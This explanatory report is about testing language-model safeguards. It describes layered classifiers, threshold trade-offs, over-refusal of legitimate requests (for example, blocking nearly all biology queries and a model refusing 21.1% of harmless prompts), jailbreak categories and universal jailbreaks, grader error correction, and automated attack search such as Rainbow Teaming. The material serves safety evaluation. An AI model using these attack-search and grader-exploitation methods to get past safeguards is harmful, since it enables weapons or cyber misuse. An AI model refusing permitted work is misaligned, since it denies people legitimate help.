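# Combining automated test generation with human red-teaming to evaluate language model safeguards

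## Safeguards, red teams and generated tests

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to respond to users. The strongest models can now give help that would be dangerous if the user intended harm. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model, GPT-6 Astra, that can find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

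Developers therefore surround such models with safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The usual way to test a safeguard is to attack it. People do some of this in structured red-teaming exercises, which are planned tests with set goals, rules, time and reporting. Much of the rest is done by automated test generation, in which software (usually another language model) writes attacks, varies them and runs them in large numbers.

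### One request, several layers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes most of what can happen after a user asks GPT-6 Astra how to scale up production of a toxin.

The request first goes through an input classifier. A safeguard classifier is a separate model, or a small probe attached to the main one, that scores requests or answers and blocks those above a threshold. OpenAI does this in two steps. A fast classifier checks only whether the conversation touches on a sensitive domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. Anything it flags goes to a more thorough model, called a safety reasoner, which classifies the content using a list of threats and blocks anything high-risk. A blocked request can still get an answer from another model. When the biology classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which is less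 capable.

If the request gets past the classifier, the model may still refuse it. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and trains its classifiers separately so that the model and the classifiers are less likely to fail together.

If the model begins to answer, an output classifier checks the text. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a second check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

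Account monitoring comes last and covers multiple conversations. A user who keeps bringing up the same toxin can cross a risk threshold even if each message looked acceptable alone. The account then goes through automated review, and sometimes human review, after which OpenAI may apply stricter refusals to it, restrict its access or ban it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a similar system, in which several classifiers run alongside the conversation and human reviewers support them.

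It is tempting to multiply these layers together. If one misses 10% of dangerous requests and another misses 10%, the pair should miss 1%. That only works if they fail on different requests, and the figures that OpenAI has published suggest they often fail on the same ones. For Astra's predecessor, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the monitors' recall, meaning the share of dangerous test cases they flagged. In cybersecurity the check on prompts caught 74.9% and the check on answers caught 79.8%. Independent failures would leave about 5% uncaught, yet the whole system missed 19.4%. In biology the same sum predicts 1.3%, and the system missed 5.2%. (The sum assumes that both checks faced the same cases. OpenAI also chose hard cases on purpose, so these are not miss rates for everyday traffic.)

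### Setting the threshold

A classifier gives each request a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which blocking starts. Suppose a service receives 10,000 biology requests in a day, of which 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are legitimate, and its classifier scores each one from 0 to 1.

| Block scores above | Dangerous requests missed (of 100) | Legitimate requests blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
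| 0.8 | 20 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1,980 |

The right-hand column shows false refusals, which are legitimate requests that were blocked. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 15 more dangerous requests and adds 396 false refusals, about 26 for each extra dangerous request stopped. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only four more and adds 1,485 false refusals, about 371 for each. Even at 0.5, five out of six blocked requests are legitimate, because legitimate requests are much more common than dangerous ones.

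How far to go down the table depends on how bad a miss would be. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, and in biology it began by blocking almost everything. Outside testing of OpenAI's models also found that a model that refused more harmful requests blocked more harmless ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous generation. OpenAI reports that the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%.

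A developer can partly avoid this trade-off by building a classifier that better distinguishes the two groups. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it and cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. The company was less precise about detection, saying that the new version still "generally" fires on harmful content and on dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends.

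The table also relies on fixed scores, but an attacker can rewrite a dangerous request until its score drops below the threshold. How often such attackers get through can't be predicted from the table, so measuring it requires adversarial tests.

### Jailbreaks and how testers sort them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable attack that works on most dangerous requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI asked outside testers for attacks that produced forbidden output on multiple examples, then tried those attacks on longer tasks.

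Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI reasons that a real cyberattack needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who must find a new jailbreak for each exchange needs far more effort and gets worse results. This seems right for long projects, but the argument is weaker when one answer is enough to do damage. A draft severity scale from Anthropic includes breadth as one of four criteria, but assessors can raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if a single output, such as one revealing an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, is severe by itself.

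Attacks can also be static, meaning fixed in advance, or adaptive, meaning they change in light of the target's responses. OpenAI ran both kinds against Astra. On a static set of attack prompts about high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The 5.8% figure understates Sol's strength in ordinary use, because OpenAI had built the set with attacker models instructed to break earlier models, so Sol faced attacks designed for models like it. To check that Astra had not merely learned to spot its training attacks, OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. That half was a held-out test, meaning the developer keeps it out of the training and tuning of the safeguard it measures.

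In the adaptive test, attackers read each answer and adjusted their approach over several turns, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt the attacker was allowed. OpenAI ran both tests on the model alone, without the classifiers, so they measure only one layer of the system described above. A grader, which can be a person or a model, decides whether each answer counts as a successful attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts the grader marks as successful, so its accuracy depends on the grader's.

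Testers need two labels for each attack. The hazard category is the kind of harm an answer could enable, such as chemical weapons. The attack category is the mechanism used to try to get past the safeguards, such as role-play. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, treats the two separately. This is useful in practice because a team that uses role-play to ask about chemical weapons, biological weapons and malware has covered three hazards but only one mechanism. If the safeguards are good at catching role-play, the results will look reassuring for all three hazards, even though the team hasn't tested other mechanisms, such as requests in a rare language.

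### What red-teaming is and is not

People use the term "red-teaming" loosely. A 2025 article by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) draws on a workshop whose participants broadly agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods and has no established best practices yet. Three related kinds of test are easy to confuse with red-teaming.

A fixed benchmark uses the same questions and scoring for every model, so the results can be compared. Because the questions don't change, the benchmark becomes less useful as developers fix the failures it exposes. A red team can choose its next attack based on the last result. Old attacks are often reused as benchmarks. Before releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer worked.

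A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. It overlaps with red-teaming, but *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes red-teaming as modelling an adversary and mapping weaknesses from that adversary's point of view, whereas penetration testers look for vulnerabilities in a particular system. The difference is plainer with chatbots, because a jailbreaker may do nothing except type into the same box as every other customer, while a successful penetration tester gets into somewhere off limits. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, think the two communities should merge because real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the ordinary software around it.

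A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards. CSET found that people often use the two terms interchangeably, and suggested testing guarded and unguarded versions of a model side by side. One of OpenAI's experiments on GPT-5.6 shows why this helps. OpenAI took a universal jailbreak found by automated search and ran it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, to measure capability, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced what the model could do. With the safeguards on, OpenAI reports that the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and 0% after further fixes. These last two figures measure the safeguards against only this attack.

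### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red teaming to the war games of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century. The American name dates from the Cold War, when the US military had some of its own people play the enemy in simulations. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) attributes the colour to that enemy, the Soviet Union. Computer security then borrowed the idea. The US standards agency NIST defines a red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack", as quoted in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025). In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended such exercises for AI.

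Red teaming changed as it moved from cybersecurity to AI. A cybersecurity red team usually tries to get into a specific target under formal rules of engagement, and the owner can often fix what it finds with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues point out that AI red teams have worked with fewer agreed procedures. Many of the weaknesses these teams find also have no known fix. A developer can block a particular jailbreak and make the next one harder to find, but the general weakness remains. Anthropic and OpenAI both say this about their own models.

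Researchers developed both automated test generation and human red-teaming for language models in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into harmful answers and released a dataset of 38,961 attacks.

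Developers now use both automated testing and human red-teaming, and the results do not always agree. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and four private red-teaming organisations tested the model for over a month using both human and automated methods. OpenAI says it mitigated everything these organisations found before launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with unusually deep access to the safeguards, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those as well, and the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

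What do generated tests and human red-teaming each add to the other? What is their combined coverage, meaning the share of relevant hazards and attack categories that testers have tried, and how thoroughly they have tried them? And what is the residual risk, meaning the chance and severity of harm once the safeguards are in place and the developer has fixed every flaw it knows about?

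## What counts as a successful attack

Every attack success rate depends on the grader's criteria, whether a person or a program wrote the attacks. Suppose a tester uses a jailbreak to ask a model how to scale up production of a toxin, and the model doesn't refuse. It might write a history of the toxin, give detailed instructions for making something else, offer only a textbook outline of the process, or list exact steps that would fail in a laboratory. A grader that only checks for refusals would count all four answers as successes, while one that requires correct, usable help would count none.

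Published studies put the threshold for success at different points along this range. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce the success rates that other researchers had reported for their attacks. One reason they give is that some studies counted any response that was not a refusal as a success, others required a real attempt at an answer, and others required the model to fulfil the request.

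Early studies used fairly lenient criteria. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that they often counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't open with a stock refusal phrase. Other researchers reused classifiers built to detect toxic language, which can overlook a dangerous answer written in neutral prose. Later graders were language models that gave a single overall verdict, and some newer ones follow a structured procedure. StrongReject, for example, scores a refusal as zero and rates other answers on how convincing and specific they are. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

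Mu ran six graders on the same two sets of human-labelled answers and found that the structured graders agreed most closely with the human labels. On the first set, of 400 answers, JADES matched the human label 92.3% of the time. On the second, harder set, which left out plain refusals, more than a third of the answers that one single-verdict grader counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. JADES's designers built the first set, but JADES also ranked first on the second, which came from the makers of a competing grader.

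The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared graders on 596 human-labelled answers. A purpose-built classifier identified 97% of the attacks that people had labelled successful, while three general chat models identified between 6% and 65%. A developer could cut its reported attack success rate by more than 90% by switching graders.

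Even a correct and detailed answer may give an attacker nothing new. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone. Anthropic then found that every weaker model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, and it classed the jailbreak as minor. (Anthropic was judging its own product here, though the comparison with other models is one that outsiders can repeat.)

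Anthropic's draft severity scale gives its lowest rating to a jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools, however well it works. One example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, that jailbreak would have been severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output would score zero for capability gain.

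### How FAR.AI graded its attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of leading models by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. GPT-5.4-mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 1, and an answer counted as a success only if all three scores reached their thresholds.

| Score | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | How fully the answer helps with the harmful request | 0.75 |
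| Relevance | How well it addresses the attacker's actual goal | 0.75 |
| Rubric fulfilment | The share of a list of harmful details that it contains | 0.5 |

The team wrote the list of details for each request by extracting the key information from ten answers by a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Only harmful details count, so a safe answer on the same topic scores zero. The threshold is lower for this score because an answer can be dangerous without containing every item. One weakness is that the list reflects how DeepSeek's model would approach the task, so a model that took a different approach could give dangerous help and still score low.

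None of the three scores measures accuracy. FAR.AI checked the grader against labels from five members of its red team, who are not experts in fields such as biology. They judged whether an answer gave actionable guidance towards the original goal, and whether technical answers were specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, but not whether answers were accurate. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy wasn't measured, but point to research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make capable models much worse at their tasks. This is consistent with OpenAI's experiment on GPT-5.6, in which a jailbreak barely lowered the model's score on cybersecurity tasks.

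The team labelled 600 answers and found 246 successes. The grader had missed 58 of these, a miss rate of 23.6%. Of the 354 failures, it had wrongly flagged eight as successes, a false positive rate of 2.3%. The miss rate varied a lot by hazard category. It was 11% in cybersecurity but 33% in biology, where the grader missed 20 of 60 successes.

These rates probably make the grader look slightly more accurate than it is. They were calculated after reviewers relabelled the 84 answers where the grader and the first labeller disagreed, which lowered the miss rate from 28.5%. Nobody relabelled the answers where the two agreed, so any mistake they shared still counts as a correct grade. All 246 successes were against Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sample also included answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the final labels contained no successes against either, so FAR.AI could not measure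 how often its grader would miss one.

### Graders that flag too much

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, had the opposite problem. Its grader missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers but flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. This was partly deliberate, because Maple and colleagues considered misses more dangerous and tuned the grader to avoid them, which tends to produce more false positives.

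MLCommons also defines success differently. Its graders score each answer from 0 to 2 on "legitimization" (whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable) and on "enablement" (whether it gives actionable help). In most hazard categories, a 2 on either is enough, so an answer that endorses a crime without explaining how to commit it counts as a successful attack under MLCommons' rules but not under FAR.AI's.

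MLCommons' error rates are based on 859 answers labelled by humans. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88), but less well on legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). Only one reviewer labelled each of the other 819, so the labels are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Attacks are hard to grade partly because jailbreaks produce strange answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers to attacks and found that four automated graders did little better than guessing. Another automated grader had already marked all of these answers as harmful, so the result applies to hard cases and shouldn't be expected to hold for a set full of plain refusals.

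The same researchers found that some attacks benefit from grading errors much more than others. If an attack tries many variations and counts as successful when the grader flags any of them, false positives accumulate. At FAR.AI's false positive rate, 100 harmless answers would produce at least one false success about 90% of the time, if the errors were independent. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that looked strongest became the weakest after the researchers corrected for false positives. These errors are a particular problem for automated test generation, whose main advantage is the number of attempts it can make.

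### Correcting the success rate

If testers know how often a grader makes each kind of error, they can estimate the true success rate. The observed rate has two parts: real successes that the grader caught, and failures that it wrongly flagged. Rearranging gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders.

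Suppose FAR.AI's grader marks 20% of answers as successes. The corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236), or about 24%. The error rates are estimates from 600 answers, and Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for that uncertainty. Here the interval runs from about 21% to 26%, even with unlimited test answers.

At low success rates, the correction goes the other way. With these error rates, the grader undercounts successes when the true rate is above about 9% and overcounts them when it is below. Suppose the grader flags 20 answers out of 1,000, or 2%. It would have flagged about 23 even if every attack had failed, so the formula gives a success rate slightly below zero. The 20 flagged answers might include several real successes or none, so somebody has to read them, which is quick. Finding successes that the grader missed takes longer, because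 it means reading a sample of the other 980.

The formula only works if the grader makes errors at the same rate on the new answers as on the labelled ones. This assumption failed badly in MLCommons' benchmark. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe answers should report a rate of at least 37.9% even when every answer is safe, yet the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. From that figure, the formula gives a true rate of −42%. The grader's error rates must therefore have been quite different on the benchmark than on the labelled answers. The benchmark used 264 base requests, while the labelled answers came from only 15.

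For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI chose its sample so that the grader had flagged about half of the answers. People found 58 successes (28%) among the 206 answers it had not flagged. If that share also held in a run where the grader flagged only 20% of answers, the grader would miss far more successes, and the true success rate would be about 42% instead of 24%. Which figure is closer depends on how much the unflagged answers in the new run resemble those in the sample, and finding out requires more human labels.

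Comparing two models is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of measuring a grader's error rates on one model's answers and applying them to another's. The correction magnifies any difference between the grader's error rates on the two models, especially when the formula's denominator is small. The denominator is 0.74 for FAR.AI's grader and 0.46 for MLCommons'. On ordinary biology exam questions, Fiedler found that it was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, with the same grader. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence.

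### From one success to a universal jailbreak

A single success shows only that one request got through once. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain (54 of 72). This threshold almost rules out false alarms, since an attack that never worked would need 54 failures graded as successes, but it makes missed successes matter much more.

As an illustration, we assume that an attack works every time and that the grader's misses are independent of one another and equally likely for every attack and every request.

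| Miss rate | Successes credited, on average (of 72) | Chance of reaching 54 |
|---|---|---|
| 23.6% (all domains) | 55 | about 67% |
| 33.3% (biology) | 48 | about 8% |
| 22.7% (low end of biology's 95% interval) | 56 | about 73% |
| 45.9% (high end of biology's 95% interval) | 39 | close to 0 |

A perfect attack would pass about two times in three at the overall miss rate and about one time in twelve at the biology miss rate. In biology, the passing score is higher than a perfect attack's average score. The interval is wide because the biology figure comes from only 60 successes.

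FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology on any of the four newest models it tested, including two that had them in every other domain. Under the assumptions above, the search could easily have found none even if a few of the attacks it tested were perfect. If ten were perfect, the chance of at least one passing would be a little under 60%, and with thirty it would be over 90%. Finding none is therefore decent evidence against a large number of universal biology jailbreaks but weak evidence against a handful.

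The assumptions are probably too pessimistic for some attacks. Long, specific answers are likely to be easier to grade than terse ones, so attacks that produce them should be easier to grade too. FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. If each perfect attack had only an 8% chance of passing, finding ten would take about 120 perfect attacks, so it seems more likely that the grader rarely missed the answers these ten produced. Separate evidence also suggests that biology safeguards are strong. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests with no jailbreak, each of the four services blocked at least 80% of them before the model could answer. Having people reread the answers from the biology attacks that came closest to passing would greatly reduce the uncertainty.

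### Measuring false refusals

An attack success rate should be reported with a false refusal rate, because a model that blocked every biology request would have no biology jailbreaks. FAR.AI found no biology jailbreaks when it tested Fable 5 in July, but Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology queries then, so the result is weak evidence about a classifier that lets biologists work.

To fix the Amazon jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A test that measured only attack success would have shown the improvement and missed the increase in false positives.

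False refusals are especially hard to judge in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A criminal trying to get into a network runs the same scan for open entry points that a security team uses to find and close them. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, handles this by scoring the request and the answer separately.

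Graders score the request before they see the answer, because a harmless answer would make the request look innocent and a dangerous one would make it look malicious. They judge what the user asked for and ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional tester. Then they score the answer by what the user would still have to do to cause harm. A user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as a working tool.

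The two scores together set the severity. If a model writes a working scanner for a user who asked to check their own code, Scale AI rates the finding as medium, but it would rate the same scanner as critical if the user had named a victim. FAR.AI's three scores don't make this distinction, but it matters less there because FAR.AI's team tried to choose requests with little or no legitimate use.

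In September 2026 Scale AI ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. A language model graded the answers and counted a violation when an answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, whose weights anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of prompts. All the closed models were below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. The grader flagged so few of the best two models' answers that it must have raised few false alarms on them. But these rates don't measure how many violations the grader missed, or how many defenders' requests the same models would refuse.

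Oathout and colleagues test for that by writing each topic in four versions and checking that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model fails if it refuses all four or answers all four. An earlier benchmark, Scale AI's *Fortress*, paired each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. Its 2025 results show why the pairing is useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly better risk score than o3 (13.0 compared with 16.0, where lower is safer), but it refused 21.1% of the harmless prompts, while o3 refused 7.4%.

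Harmless prompts written for a benchmark may be more obviously harmless than what real users type. Scale Labs, part of the same company, instead used 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students defend computer systems. Individually, their requests can look like an attacker's, but the competition had authorised the work, so the researchers could count a refusal as false without guessing the user's intent.

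## How tests are generated automatically

Once a program can grade answers, it can run the rest of the test too. The 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues worked this way, and later designs keep its loop of writing a test, running it and grading the answer. They differ mainly in what the program records after each test and how that record affects the next one.

### Crossing two lists

The simplest design starts with a list of harmful requests and a list of transformations, which are ways of rewriting a request, such as turning it into a role-play. The program applies every transformation to every request, so 200 requests and 12 transformations make 2,400 tests. Each test has a known hazard category and attack category, and testers can rerun the whole set on another model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) did this on a large scale, running 18 red-teaming methods against 33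 models and defences.

This design doesn't optimise anything, and it requires a test for every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly if testers stack transformations. Twelve transformations make 132 ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered triples, so trying every stack of up to three on 200 requests would take 292,800 tests. The results also depend on what is on the list. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran one expert-written template against several models. It worked on 91% of requests to Mixtral-8x7B and 14% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the 14% doesn't show how Claude would handle other attacks.

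### Writing tests from a taxonomy

A language model can write far more test requests than a team of people can. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe HARM, a system that writes requests from a taxonomy. They started with an existing taxonomy of terms related to bias and had GPT-4 produce similar ones for seven other kinds of risk, such as crime and privacy. They divided the resulting eight risk categories into 71 axes, then 274 buckets and finally 2,255 descriptors.

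To write a test, HARM picks a few descriptors, adds some human-written questions as examples, and prompts GPT-3.5 for new questions in one of six styles, such as role-play or a false premise. It counts the questions each descriptor already has and favours those with the fewest, which spreads its roughly 128,000 questions evenly across the taxonomy.

The even spread makes weak spots easier to see. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, had a safety score of 96 out of 100 for crime but 76 for environmental and social ethics. HARM is also cheap to reuse, because the same opening questions work for every model. (A second stage continues the conversation with an attacker model trained on human red-teaming dialogues. Over five rounds, the average safety scores of four of the six models fell every time.)

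A test set can cover a taxonomy evenly and still cover the risks poorly, because the number of tests for each hazard depends on how many descriptors GPT-4 listed for it, not on how much harm it could do. A hazard with no descriptor gets no deliberate tests, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy may miss some malicious intentions.

### Searching with the grader's score

A program can also use the grader's score to improve its attacks. An attacker model writes an attack, receives the score for the target's answer, then revises the attack and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit. Each run optimises the attack for one request.

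More searching doesn't always help. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a simple revision loop used about 26 model calls per test, while a tree search, which follows several lines of revision at once, used around 700. The tree search raised the success rate from 53% to 66% on GPT-4o, but both methods succeeded 60% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B.

The search keeps any attack that raises the score, including attacks that only exploit the grader's mistakes. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) found this problem when attacks were selected by their score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. These attacks had a higher success rate than those from a different selection method when Llama Guard graded them, but a lower one when graded by GPT-4, which had played no part in the selection. The search also stalled once attacks reached Llama Guard's maximum score, because no new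 attack could score higher.

### Rainbow Teaming's grid

A program that searches for one successful attack at a time can keep finding the same kind. Rainbow Teaming is a quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for the best example of each kind instead of the best overall. It stores its attacks in a grid, with hazard categories on one axis and attack styles on the other, and keeps the most effective attack it has found for each cell.

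Here is an invented three-by-three grid. Each number is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target's answer was unsafe.

| | Role-play | Rare language | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Malware | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The search might go like this:

1. The program picks an existing attack at random (fraud, role-play) and a different cell to improve (malware, rare language). A language model rewrites the attack twice, once to change the hazard and once to change the style. The target answers, and the grader finds this answer more harmful than the one the cell's old attack produced. The new attack replaces the old one, and the cell's score rises from 0.2 to 0.6.
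2. The program picks the new malware attack and tries to adapt it for chemical weapons in a rare language. The target refuses, so the cell keeps its old attack.
3. The program picks the malware attack that uses false authority and tries to adapt it for chemical weapons. The rewrite is almost identical to the original, so the program discards it without testing it.
4. The program picks the malware attack from step 1 again and adapts it for chemical weapons with false authority. This time the answer is more harmful than the old one, and the cell's score rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

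The attack that improved the chemical weapons cell in step 4 therefore descends from a fraud attack. Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether adapting attacks from other cells helps. A version that wrote every attack from scratch and one that revised attacks only within their own cells both did worse.

The program picks the attack to rewrite at random, but it strongly favours low-scoring cells when picking which cell to improve. With the researchers' settings, each extra 0.1 in a cell's score divides its chance of being picked by about 2.7. In the starting grid, each of the two cells at 0.1 would be picked about 36% of the time, and fraud by role-play about once in 8,000 picks. The scores affect only this choice. A language model decides whether a new attack gets into the grid by comparing the two answers directly, which makes the grader harder to exploit and lets the search continue after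 scores reach their maximum.

The real grid had ten hazards and ten styles, and the search ran for 2,000 rounds. Each round took seven model calls on a batch of attacks: two to rewrite, one to answer and four to compare. A run took about two days on a large cluster of graphics processors. By the end, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the 100 attacks in the grid as successful against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

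That success rate depends on how much repetition the testers allow. Without the filter that discarded the rewrite in step 3, the success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of overlap in the attacks' wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The program was filling the grid with near-duplicates of a few strong attacks. Even with the filter, two attacks derived from the same one can still be nearly identical, because the filter compares each new attack only with the one it came from.

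The grid's labels can also be wrong, because the program files each attack under the hazard and style it requested without checking the style of the result. A full column for rare languages shows that the program requested attacks in those languages, but somebody has to read a sample to see whether it received them. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories and the limit of one attack per cell as limitations. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removes the one-attack limit by keeping every attack that is good enough.

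Rainbow Teaming can also choose whichever request in a hazard category is easiest to get through. It did much worse when it had to obtain specific answers. It obtained 41 of 100 specified harmful behaviours according to Llama Guard, and 7 according to the benchmark's own classifier. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, which also specified the requests, it succeeded 18% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B and never on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

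Another experiment shows why a developer should rerun the search after fixing what it found. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to refuse 1,200 of the generated attacks. On 300 held-out attacks from the same generator, the success rate dropped from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the full search again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. The held-out attacks were new to the model, but they were a fixed set found by searching against its old version.

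### Rewarding variety

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model by rewarding it when an attack works. The attacker is prone to collapse, meaning that it finds something that works and repeats it. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated red teaming usually either repeats known strategies or produces novel attacks that don't work.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get both variety and success by splitting the job in two. First, a language model lists many different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the grader. One harmless example is to make the target urge the user to exercise, with the question "Does this text urge daily exercise?" Then the attacker makes a series of attempts at each goal, and its reward is a product:

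reward = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and the difference term only to later ones. Because the terms multiply, an attacker can't make up for repetition with success alone. The brevity term is meant to keep attackers from padding their attacks with irrelevant text to make them look different.

The difference term is one minus the new attack's similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. Two attacks can look different just because they are about different crimes, so the method tries to compare tactics rather than topics. It converts each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removes the part that the embeddings of the goals can account for. The remainder mostly reflects style.

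They trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo and compared several kinds of reward. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rewarded for meeting varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
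| Same, but comparing style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's attacks succeeded 17 percentage points less often than those trained with a reward for success alone, but they were much more varied. These success rates come from a general moderation classifier, which checks only whether an answer is unsafe in some way. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the answer met the attack's assigned goal, the rates for the last two attackers fell to 3%. The training reward had averaged the scores from these two checks, and the attackers mostly learned to satisfy the easier one. A developer testing a chemical weapons classifier would learn little from an attacker that had learned to provoke offensive language instead.

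The method also needs a training run for each attacker, and results varied considerably between runs. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that diversity rewards based on past attempts encourage variety early in training but then weaken.

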